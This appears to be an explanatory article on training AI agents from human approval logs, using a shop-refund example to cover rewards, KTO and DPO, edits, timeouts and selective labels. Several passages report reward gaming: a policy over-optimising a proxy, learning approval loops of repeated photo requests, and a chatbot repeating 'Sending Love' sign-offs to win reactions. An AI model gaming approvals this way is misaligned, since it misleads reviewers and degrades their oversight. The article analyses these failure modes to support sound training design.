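# Training AI policies on human approval: rewards from approval logs, bias correction and the preservation of human responsibility

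## Approval decisions, approval logs and reinforcement learning

Some AI systems act on a person's behalf, for example by sending money, running commands or changing software. Many of them ask a person to approve or reject certain actions before taking them. Developers can keep those decisions and train the system on them, so that it proposes actions people are more likely to approve. The general method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Its best-known use with human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Unlike ordinary RLHF data, approvals come from people trying to get work done, who often decide in a hurry, based on whatever the screen shows, and usually aren't thinking about training.

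An online shop might use an AI agent, a system that acts through other software rather than only answering in text, to handle complaints. A customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message and the order history and proposes a full refund, a half refund or a refusal. A clerk must approve or reject the proposal before anything happens.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

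The complaint and the order history form the *context* (called the *state* in textbooks), and each possible proposal is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in a given context. In current systems it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, say 0.5 for the full refund, 0.3 for the half refund and 0.2 for the refusal. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. For now, it is 1 when the clerk approves and 0 when she rejects, which is the crudest of several possible conversions.

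An agent that takes many steps collects rewards at different times. The standard objective, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an approval two steps away counts for 0.81. If the agent first asks for a photograph, then reads the reply, then proposes a refund, *discounting* determines how much credit the request for the photograph earns. RLHF for language models mostly does without this. Lambert describes a prompt and its answer as a complete episode, with one reward for the whole answer and γ = 1, a set-up that the literature calls a bandit problem. A single refund proposal fits that mould well enough. A programming agent that runs two hundred commands, each of which changes what the next one can do, fits it badly.

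*Policy gradient* methods change the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward J. For a single decision with action a in context x,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \,\right].$$

The update tries an action, observes the reward and makes that action more probable in proportion to the reward. Suppose the clerk approves the full refund in 90% of cases like this one, the half refund in 60% and the refusal in 30%. Weighting these rates by the policy's current probabilities gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per action and turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The gradient for each score is then the action's probability times the difference between its approval rate and 0.69. This gives +0.105 for the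 full refund, −0.027 for the half refund and −0.078 for the refusal. The half refund becomes less probable, even though the clerk approves it 60% of the time, because its approval rate is below the policy's current average.

Without a brake, these updates end in a policy that proposes the full refund every time. The usual brake is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point π_ref:

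$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}.$$

For a single decision, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The probability of a full refund rises from 0.5 to about 0.69 with β = 0.5, and to 0.97 with β = 0.1. Lambert gives over-optimisation as the reason for the penalty. The reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and an optimiser that maximises it aggressively tends to find cases where it differs from what they want.

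During training, an AI policy may produce far more proposals than any clerk could judge. Developers therefore fit a second network, called a *reward model*, to the judgments they have and use it to predict the reward for the rest.

### History

Training on a person's verdicts is older than language models. In Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), people watched a program play Tetris and sent it positive or negative signals. The program fitted a simple model to those signals and took whichever move the model scored highest. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the self-taught programs in the comparison cleared at most five. The best of those programs eventually cleared over 586,000. TAMER maximised only the immediate reward, on the assumption that the trainer had already weighed each move's long-term effects. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed something similar for far more capable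 systems, in an essay reproduced in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. His agent would estimate how highly an overseer would rate each action after long consideration, and take the one with the highest estimate. In 2017 *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, replaced ratings with comparisons. People saw two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. In the robotics tasks, about 700 such answers nearly matched training on the true reward, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Language-model developers adopted comparisons from 2019 onwards. Approval of single actions has since returned as a security measure in agents that people use at work.

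### Approval, preference and correctness

Comparisons and approvals carry different information. Suppose the kettle is three years old and the shop owes the customer nothing. The clerk would reject a refund of €40 and also one of €20, but if someone asks her which is better she picks €20. Christiano and colleagues model such a choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two options:

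$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

Adding 100 to both rewards does not change the predicted probability that a person prefers one option to the other. Comparisons alone therefore don't show whether either option is good, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. An approval does show that an option is acceptable, but not whether it is better than another approved option. If the clerk would approve both refunds for the cracked kettle, the record contains two approvals and no ranking.

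Whether an approval was correct depends on what happens afterwards. If the customer copied the photograph of the crack from another shop's website, the clerk may have made a reasonable decision and the shop still lost €40. The clerk may also have approved without looking and been correct because the customer was honest. Arbital gives the example of a chess program that seeks approval. It plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that are good.

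Rating actions in hindsight can lead an agent to take bad risks, which the same essay illustrates with a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapse, while the overseer knows for certain whether it will hold. If the overseer gives a rating of 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to all others, the agent drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano advises rating the action on what the agent could know beforehand, or letting the rating reflect the size of the possible loss, and probably both. A log that records only yes or no omits the size of the loss, so a wrongly approved refund of €4,000 looks the same as one of €4.

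The shop wants its agent to take *acceptable* actions, meaning those that a fully informed and attentive reviewer would approve. A real clerk's approval and a good outcome are both evidence that an action was acceptable, but either can be misleading.

### Where agents ask for approval

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agents as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause mid-task for a person's decision. Most of these pauses concern a single command or call to another program. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requests approval by default before running shell commands. Manus, a general-purpose agent, requests it before terminal commands, and ChatGPT's Actions feature requests it before calls to outside services.

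Products differ more in the options they give reviewers than in their prompts. ChatGPT's Actions offer allow and deny, with almost no explanation on the screen. Claude Code shows the text of the command and adds "always allow", which approves later commands of the same kind in advance. Wang and colleagues found that this combination of yes, no and a remembered choice was the most common in production. It is awkward for training because a single click may cover hundreds of later actions that nobody looked at. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer change the details of an action before approving it. Administrators of Cursor, a code editor, can choose between allowing an action, warning, requiring a further check and denying.

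Other approvals cover larger pieces of work. Devin, a programming agent, submits a plan before it starts and a pull request (a bundle of proposed code changes) when it finishes, and the reviewer can comment on the plan. A single approval covers every step in the plan, so the log cannot show which steps the reviewer liked. Code reviewers usually see a *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions. Wang and colleagues observe that diffs and plans give a reviewer the most information but are also the rarest, and that most daily approvals are based on a one-line raw command.

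Whether a person sees an action at all depends on settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's manual mode asks the user, while in auto mode a classifier reviews actions instead, and users can switch modes mid-session with a keystroke. Anthropic also says that in some modes Claude Code can approve a call before a developer's own approval routine runs, although no standing permission can approve deletions of critical files. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that letting commands run unasked inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach, cut the number of prompts by 84%. Actions that run without a prompt leave no human decision to train on, and they are far from a random sample of all actions.

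### One record in an approval log

The *approval log* collects what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw and what she did. A record complete enough for training might look like this for the cracked kettle:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Text of the complaint; order history; no earlier refunds |
| Proposed action | Full refund of €40 |
| Evidence shown | Complaint and one photograph, without the order history |
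| Reviewer | Clerk 17 |
| Decision | Approve (other values: reject, edit, skip, timeout) |
| Time taken | 4 seconds |
| Later outcome | No dispute within 60 days |
| Logging policy's probability | 0.5 |
| Review probability | 0.2 |

Systems often store too little about the context and the proposed action. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, a design for making approvals enforceable, point out that the log entry "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the work she approved. They also used public data to test reusing old decisions for matching new cases. For writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the writer had actually done. The test matched cases on the preceding text and the prompt template but not on the suggestion itself, which probably explains much of the gap. A reward model fitted to records that coarse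 would be trained on contradictory decisions for apparently identical cases.

The log has a separate field for the evidence shown to the reviewer because the agent often has more information than the reviewer does. If the order history contained five earlier refunds and the clerk's screen left them out, her approval is little evidence that the refund was acceptable. Without this field, a developer cannot tell whether a mistaken approval was due to a careless clerk or a badly designed screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues store a fixed snapshot of the evidence together with the version of the software that displayed it, but concede that they cannot capture anything the reviewer saw elsewhere. Recording the reviewer's identity lets a developer distinguish strict clerks from lenient ones, so that the agent's score does not depend on who was on shift.

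An approval log needs more than two values for a decision. If the clerk changes €40 to €30 and then approves, a log that keeps only the final version credits the policy with her correction. The Guarded Commits design avoids this by recording the original, the change and the result. A skip or a timeout leaves the proposal unjudged. Knox and Stone treated silence as the absence of a label, and a shop that counted timeouts as rejections would penalise its agent for anything it proposed while the reviewer was at lunch. Of the three real data sets that Bindschaedler and colleagues examined, only the smallest, with 1,447 writing sessions, records approvals, edits and rejections. The code review data set lacks edits, and the translation data set lacks rejections.

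Four seconds is little time to review a complaint and a photograph, and the time taken is often the only sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Measuring that time requires two timestamps, one for when the prompt appeared and one for the answer. The translation data have neither. The later outcome is usually recorded in another system, such as the payment provider's, and arrives weeks afterwards. If nobody joins it to the log, approvals can only be judged against other approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that agreement with recorded decisions does not measure correctness. The outcome field is also necessarily incomplete, because the shop can observe whether a refund it paid led to a dispute, but not whether a refund it rejected would have led to one if paid.

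The last two fields are only for training. Auditors have little use for them, which may be why Bindschaedler and colleagues don't include them in their list of fields for an approval: evidence, reviewer, version of the approval rules and timestamps. The *logging policy* is the policy that produced the proposals in the log, and the recorded probability is how often that policy would make the logged proposal. If the old policy refused a refund with probability 0.2 and a new candidate would refuse with probability 0.6, each logged refusal should count three times when a developer estimates how well the candidate would perform. The agent has to record the probability when it acts, because nobody can recompute it once the old network is no longer available.

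The *review probability* is the chance that a proposal reaches a person. If it is 0.2, each reviewed refund represents five similar ones. If a rule always exempts some kinds of cases from review, their review probability is zero and weighting cannot make up for the missing decisions. Counting these cases as approved can mislabel many of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a rule that would have let short, apparently low-risk passages skip review, using 236,532 machine translations that people had already checked. Editors had changed roughly 63% of the additional passages that the rule would have exempted.

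## How an approval becomes a reward

A training algorithm needs a number to increase or a label to fit, so developers must convert log entries into one or the other. They can do this in several ways, each with a different assumption about what the reviewer meant by her click. Suppose the shop's log holds thirty decisions on complaints like the one about the cracked kettle. The clerk approved nine of ten full refunds, six of ten half refunds and three of ten refusals. For now, we treat these rates as her real judgment, although reviewers also make mistakes.

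### Approval as a direct reward

A reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection works as long as the agent has to propose something every time. But many agents can also leave a case to the clerk, which earns 0. A proposal with a 1% chance of approval earns 0.01 on average, so the policy learns to propose something every time, and the clerk has to reject many proposals that had little chance of approval.

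A threshold t between 0 and 1 fixes this. The developer sets the reward to 1 − t for an approval, −t for a rejection and 0 for no proposal. If the clerk approves with probability p, the expected reward of proposing is

$$p(1-t) + (1-p)(-t) = p - t,$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.7, the full refund is worth +0.2, the half refund −0.1 and the refusal −0.4. The agent proposes full refunds here, and leaves alone any complaint for which no proposal reaches 70%. The subtraction matters only because "no proposal" stays at 0. If the agent must always propose something, lowering every reward by t leaves the best policy unchanged.

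A developer can derive t from the time that proposals save or waste. If an approved proposal saves the clerk G minutes and a rejected one wastes C minutes, proposing saves time on average when pG > (1 − p)C, which gives t = C/(G + C). With four minutes saved and one wasted, t is 0.2. This calculation includes only the clerk's time, and a refund that she approves by mistake counts as a full success.

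The code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains the training with an example in which the model should show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0, so one acceptance offsets three rejections. The reward Cursor uses in production also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

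The alternative is to filter the model's output without changing the model. Jain cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant. Copilot used a small statistical model with 11 features to score each situation, and showed no suggestion when the score fell below 15%. Cursor's developers guess that the score predicted acceptance. They chose to train the suggestion model itself because it had already learned a detailed representation of the code.

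The policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the current policy, so once training has changed the model, decisions about an older version's suggestions can't be used directly to estimate it. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh decisions, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. A shop with fifty complaints a day collects too few decisions to do this.

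The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users gained mainly by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want. The post doesn't report the quality of the accepted code. It also doesn't show how much of the higher acceptance rate came from better suggestions and how much from the model being more selective, since a model can raise its rate just by keeping to easy cases.

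### A reward model fitted to approvals

A reward model fitted to an approval log takes the context and a proposed action and outputs a predicted approval probability p̂. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,y \log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\,\right],$$

where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the clerk approves and 2.30 if she rejects, and the average cost is lowest when the prediction equals the true approval rate. This assumes that whatever influenced the clerk is also in the model's input. If she rejected a refund because of a note that the log doesn't contain, the model can only treat the rejection as chance.

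*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned the "Love" reactions that users can attach to its chatbot's answers into a reward. A Love reaction is voluntary and doesn't decide whether anything goes ahead, so it carries less weight than an approval, but the conversion is the same. The team labelled an answer 1 if it had received a Love reaction and 0 if not, then trained a language model to predict the label. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction on the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the reaction rate in live tests.

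Only about 0.1% of answers received a reaction, so the researchers oversampled the positive examples until they made up 10% of the training data. Oversampling raises the predicted probabilities but preserves their order. Going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 111, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real rate of about 0.9%. This doesn't matter if the developer only ranks answers, but a developer has to convert the predictions back before comparing them with a threshold t.

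The next step is to train the policy against the fitted reward r with the KL penalty. Lambert derives the earlier rule for the best policy by rearranging the objective. Written out, with a normalising factor Z(x), the rule is

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

For any policy π in context x,

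$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Z(x) doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore at π = π\*.

If the starting policy proposes two actions equally often and their approval rates are 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio of their new probabilities is exp(0.3/β). At β = 1 the ratio is 1.35, and the action with the higher approval rate gets 57% of their combined probability. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 20.1, and that action gets 95%.

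The outcome also depends on how the developer defines the reward r. If r is the logarithm of the approval probability, the policy chooses the better action 60% of the time at β = 1, the same result as training it to imitate only its approved proposals. If r is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which many classifiers compute internally, it chooses the better action 86% of the time. Because log-odds also magnify differences near certainty, raising an approval rate from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the reward more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Training therefore puts the most weight on cases that the clerk already approves almost every time.

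Han and colleagues trained their chatbot with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love, and varied only the weight on Love. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the reaction rate by 9.7%. A weight of 0.3 raised it by 28% but lowered the helpfulness score more. With too much weight on Love, the chatbot began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The Love reward model also gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward instead. A refund agent's justified refusals could also be scored too low if customers rather than clerks gave the verdicts.

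### Training on yes and no without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used shortcut that skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for r gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The log-ratio between a policy and its starting point can represent the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the context. That term cancels when a person compares two answers to the same context, so direct preference optimization (DPO) can train the policy directly on the comparison. An approval log contains few such pairs because the clerk usually sees one proposal per complaint.

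Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the missing second answer with a reference point. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and are more sensitive to losses. With r_θ for the log-ratio between the current policy and its starting point, the value of a logged action is

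$$v(x,a) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if approved,}\\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if rejected,} \end{cases}$$

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss is the average of λ − v, with λ_D for approved and λ_U for rejected actions. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the current policy from its starting point, and in practice the program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. Training makes approved actions more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to how far the policy has moved overall.

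KTO's formula sets a threshold for how often an action must be approved to get an upward pull. Suppose the clerk approves an action with probability p each time it comes up. The curve σ has the same slope at u and −u, so approvals and rejections pull in opposite directions with strengths that differ only by their weights. The net pull has the sign of pλ_D − (1 − p)λ_U, which is positive when p exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights the threshold is 0.5, so the half refund, approved 60% of the time, gets an upward pull. Its probability can still fall if the full refund gets a stronger pull, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

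Approval logs are often lopsided. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) is between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of approved and rejected examples. For 9,000 approvals and 1,000 rejections, with λ_D = 1, this puts λ_U between 6 and 9. At λ_U = 9, the threshold is 0.9, the average approval rate in the log, so an action counts as good only if the clerk approves it more than 90% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting rejections even more heavily when avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones.

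An example loses influence when its log-ratio is far from the reference point z₀ in either direction. If β = 0.1 and an approved text's log-ratio is 50 below z₀, the slope of σ is about 1/38 of its maximum. A mistaken approval therefore does little damage, but the policy may also never learn from an unusual text that the clerk was right to approve. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge both effects.

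KTO scored higher than DPO in its developers' own tests. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, a language model scored 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO, or 50.0 when KTO used only one answer from each pair. The labels for that training came from an AI model, not from human reviewers. On another data set, with GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained with KTO on one answer per prompt won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, and one trained with DPO won 60%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the difference could be due to chance.

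Later work suggests that the two methods perform about equally well. *Humanline* (2025) describes how to compare them fairly, by splitting each pair into two labelled examples and doubling KTO's batch size so that both methods take the same number of steps. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained code-writing models with both methods on the same pool of passing and failing programs. The two methods differed by no more than 0.012 on any of the seven reported scores. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to language models that don't write word by word.

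Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), a close relative of KTO, treats the log-ratio as the output of a classifier that separates approved from rejected answers. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that the classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. BCO's reference point is halfway between the average log-ratios of the approved and the rejected examples. Lambert considers the choice among such algorithms far less important than the initial model and the data. The main argument for using KTO or BCO on an approval log is that they accept the data as the clerk produced it.

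### Approval as a comment on the current policy

The methods described so far assume that a verdict depends only on the action and its context. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give feedback that way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green squares. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, and in the third round it always took a safe detour.

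Workers praised or punished the same action depending on what the dog had done before. Those who had watched the dog walk straight through the green squares in the first two rounds gave the first step of the detour 9.8 on average. Those who had already seen the detour twice gave that step −18.3, and those who had seen the shortest safe route gave it −10.8.

Feedback of this kind resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*:

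$$A(x,a) = Q(x,a) - V(x),$$

where Q is the expected total reward after taking action a, and V is the expected total reward under the current policy. In the refund example, with approval rates in the place of Q, the policy that pays in full half the time averages 0.69, so the half refund has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.69 = −0.09. If the agent instead refused 80% of complaints and split the rest evenly between the two refunds, the average would be 0.39 and the half refund's advantage would be +0.21.

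MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH. It changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x),$$

where f is the person's feedback and α is the step size. For a single decision this is the policy gradient with feedback in the place of reward. The two differ once an agent takes several steps. Suppose the clerk approves every request for another photograph and also the refund at the end, and each approval counts as 1. If the approvals are rewards with γ = 0.9, an immediate refund earns 1, one request followed by a refund earns 1.9, and ten requests followed by a refund earn 6.9. The policy learns to keep asking for photographs. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such loops led to unintended behaviour. In its basic form COACH credits each approval only to the action that the person judged, so a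 request gets nothing from the approvals that come after it. Two later designs, MONA and decoupled approval, address the wider problem of a policy that influences its own approval.

If verdicts depend on the policy, a log that covers several versions of the agent can be misleading. Suppose the clerk's six approvals of half refunds date from the spring, when the agent refused nearly everything, and her four rejections date from the autumn, when it usually paid in full. A reward model fitted to all ten verdicts learns an approval rate of 60%. Under COACH's interpretation, only the rejections apply to the current policy, and they make the agent less likely to offer a half refund.

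It's unclear whether clerks behave like the dog trainers, who knew that they were teaching. Teachers praise improvement, but a clerk who decides whether the shop pays out €20 has good reason to apply the same standard all year. Developers could check this in their own logs by comparing reviewers' decisions on near-identical proposals from different versions of the agent.

MacGlashan and colleagues also describe Policy Shaping, an earlier method that treats feedback as probabilistic evidence about which policy is right. A simple version follows from Bayes' rule. Assume that each verdict correctly identifies whether an action is optimal with probability C, independently of the others, and that both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. After n₊ approvals and n₋ rejections,

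$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = n_+ - n_-.$$

With C = 0.8, six approvals and four rejections give a 94% probability that the half refund is optimal. With sixty approvals and forty rejections it is practically certain, although the approval rate is still 60%. A fitted reward model uses that rate as a measure of how good the action is. In Policy Shaping, each approval or rejection is a noisy answer to whether the action is optimal, so more feedback at the same rate increases the certainty.

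The same thirty decisions can therefore train very different agents. With a direct reward and t = 0.7, making no proposal is better than proposing a half refund. With a fitted reward model, β = 0.1 and the starting policy from the earlier example, half refunds fall from 30% of proposals to about 3%. An agent that picked actions in proportion to their Policy Shaping probabilities would propose half refunds almost as often as full ones.

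### Edits and interventions

Reviewers' actions other than approving and rejecting need their own coding. The coding below combines published practice with inference from it.

| Log entry | Label for the agent's proposal | What else the entry offers |
|---|---|---|
| Edit that refines the proposal | Approved | A pair: the edited version over the original |
| Edit that replaces the decision | Rejected | The reviewer's version, as an example to imitate |
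| Person takes over midway | Interrupted step rejected, earlier steps unlabelled | The person's own steps, as examples |
| Reviewer saw it and moved on | Rejected | Nothing |
| Skip or timeout, no sign that anyone read it | Unlabelled | The response rate for such proposals |
| Declared abstention | Unlabelled | The reason given |

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents, is the source of the distinction between the two kinds of edit. A CHAP record of an edit includes the reviewer's reason and can carry a flag, `intent_preserved`, which is true if the reviewer expressed the same decision differently and false if she substituted another one. For example, the flag is true if the clerk softens the agent's message to the customer but keeps the €40 refund, and false if she changes the refund to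 €20. Without the flag, both look like an edit followed by an approval. A developer who then counts every edit as an approval rewards the wrong refund amounts, while one who counts every edit as a rejection penalizes correct refunds because their messages were reworded.

Shahid and colleagues point out that the two kinds of edit call for different fixes. Frequent refinements suggest that the agent reaches the right decision but presents it badly, while frequent replacements suggest poor decisions. The flag is optional, though, and the standard doesn't define it exactly, so two reviewers may use it differently. Shahid and colleagues also warn against treating edits as ground truth, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. They list the conditions under which edits can safely be used in training as an open research question.

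Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, trained agents on replacements in Atari games and simulated motorway driving. A person, or a program in the person's place, looked at a short stretch of behaviour and could name a better action for one moment in it. The agent keeps a score Q(x, a) for every action, and the corrected action a_L enters through a *margin loss*:

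$$\max_a \big[\,Q(x,a) + \ell(a_L,a)\,\big] - Q(x,a_L),$$

where ℓ is 0 for the corrected action and a fixed margin for all others. Suppose the agent scores the full refund at 0.8 and the half refund at 0.7, the clerk changes full to half, and the margin is 0.05. The loss is 0.85 − 0.7 = 0.15, and it reaches zero only when the half refund leads every alternative by at least 0.05.

Jiang and colleagues allowed for errors in the corrections by combining them with a rough, hand-written reward. They expected the two sources to usually be wrong in different situations, and agents trained on both did better than agents trained on either alone. The benefit disappears where both sources miss the same thing. If the clerk ignores earlier refunds and the hand-written reward omits them, the combination won't detect a customer who claims every month.

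Edits also let developers grade proposals. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) fits reward models to ordered ratings such as bad, neutral and good. Each training step takes one example per grade, ranks the examples by predicted reward and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and grade. For three examples with grades 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. A developer could give rejections and replacements grade 0, refinements grade 1 and unchanged approvals grade 2, without deciding whether a refinement is worth 0.5 or 0.8.

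Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the solutions of their method always include the person's true reward. In a study with human raters on two simulated robot tasks, the method still beat an earlier rating-based one, even though participants differed widely.

An intervention happens while the work is under way, for example when a programmer stops an agent halfway through a series of commands and finishes the job by hand. The commands before the interruption are hard to interpret, because letting them run suggests approval only if the programmer was watching. Jiang and colleagues note that methods based on intervention need a person's continuous attention, which most people hope to avoid by using an agent.

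### Skips and timeouts

Giving an entry a reward of 0 is different from leaving it out of training. If approval earns 1, rejection earns 0 and the average reward is 0.69, a timeout coded as 0 counts against the proposal as much as a rejection does. In COACH, by contrast, feedback of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. With a fitted reward model or an ordinary policy gradient, a developer who wants a timeout to have no effect has to drop the entry.

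Counting timeouts as rejections can change how proposals rank, because proposals for the same complaint seldom time out equally often. If they did, the practice would do little harm, since every approval rate would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. Suppose the clerk approves 90% of the carefully explained proposals she reads, but they are so long that half of them time out. She approves 60% of the curt proposals she reads, and only 5% of them time out. If timeouts count as rejections, a careful proposal scores 0.45 and a curt one 0.57, so the policy learns to explain less.

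Treating silence as a rejection is easier to justify in code completion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from a reinforcement-learning software project, counts a suggestion as rejected when the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit instead. Someone who keeps typing has probably seen the suggestion and decided not to use it. But the rule also counts a rejection when the programmer is away from the keyboard. If timeouts and edits were logged separately, the developer could drop those cases.

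Shahid and colleagues require that a considered "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, timeout and failure. The clerk's abstention doesn't show whether the refund was acceptable, but her reason for abstaining can show what to fix. If she abstains because the screen didn't show the order history, the screen needs fixing, and the refund itself may have been fine. If she abstains because the amount exceeds her authority, the agent should have sent the case to her manager, and the developer can train it to do so.

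## Actions that nobody reviewed

So far the clerk has judged every proposal. But most reviewers see only some of an agent's actions, and even a carefully kept approval log has gaps.

| What happened to the action | Reviewer's verdict | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and approved | Recorded | Observable |
| Reviewed and rejected | Recorded | Missing |
| Ran without review | Missing | Observable |
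| Never proposed by the logging policy | Missing | Missing |

The old agent decided what to propose, somebody decided which refunds the clerk should see, and the clerk decided which ones to pay, so these gaps aren't random. The missing cases tend to differ from the recorded ones, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

Data have *selective labels* when a human decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives bail, lending and hiring as examples. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for his trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the effect on a trained model. The developers want the model to learn P(Y | X), the chance of an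 outcome Y given the facts X, but it learns P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a person let the case through.

A model that the shop trains on paid refunds learns how refunds turn out after a clerk has rejected the suspicious ones, so its predictions will probably be too optimistic if the shop then uses it without a clerk. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation has the same weakness, because the data come from the decision system that developers are trying to improve.

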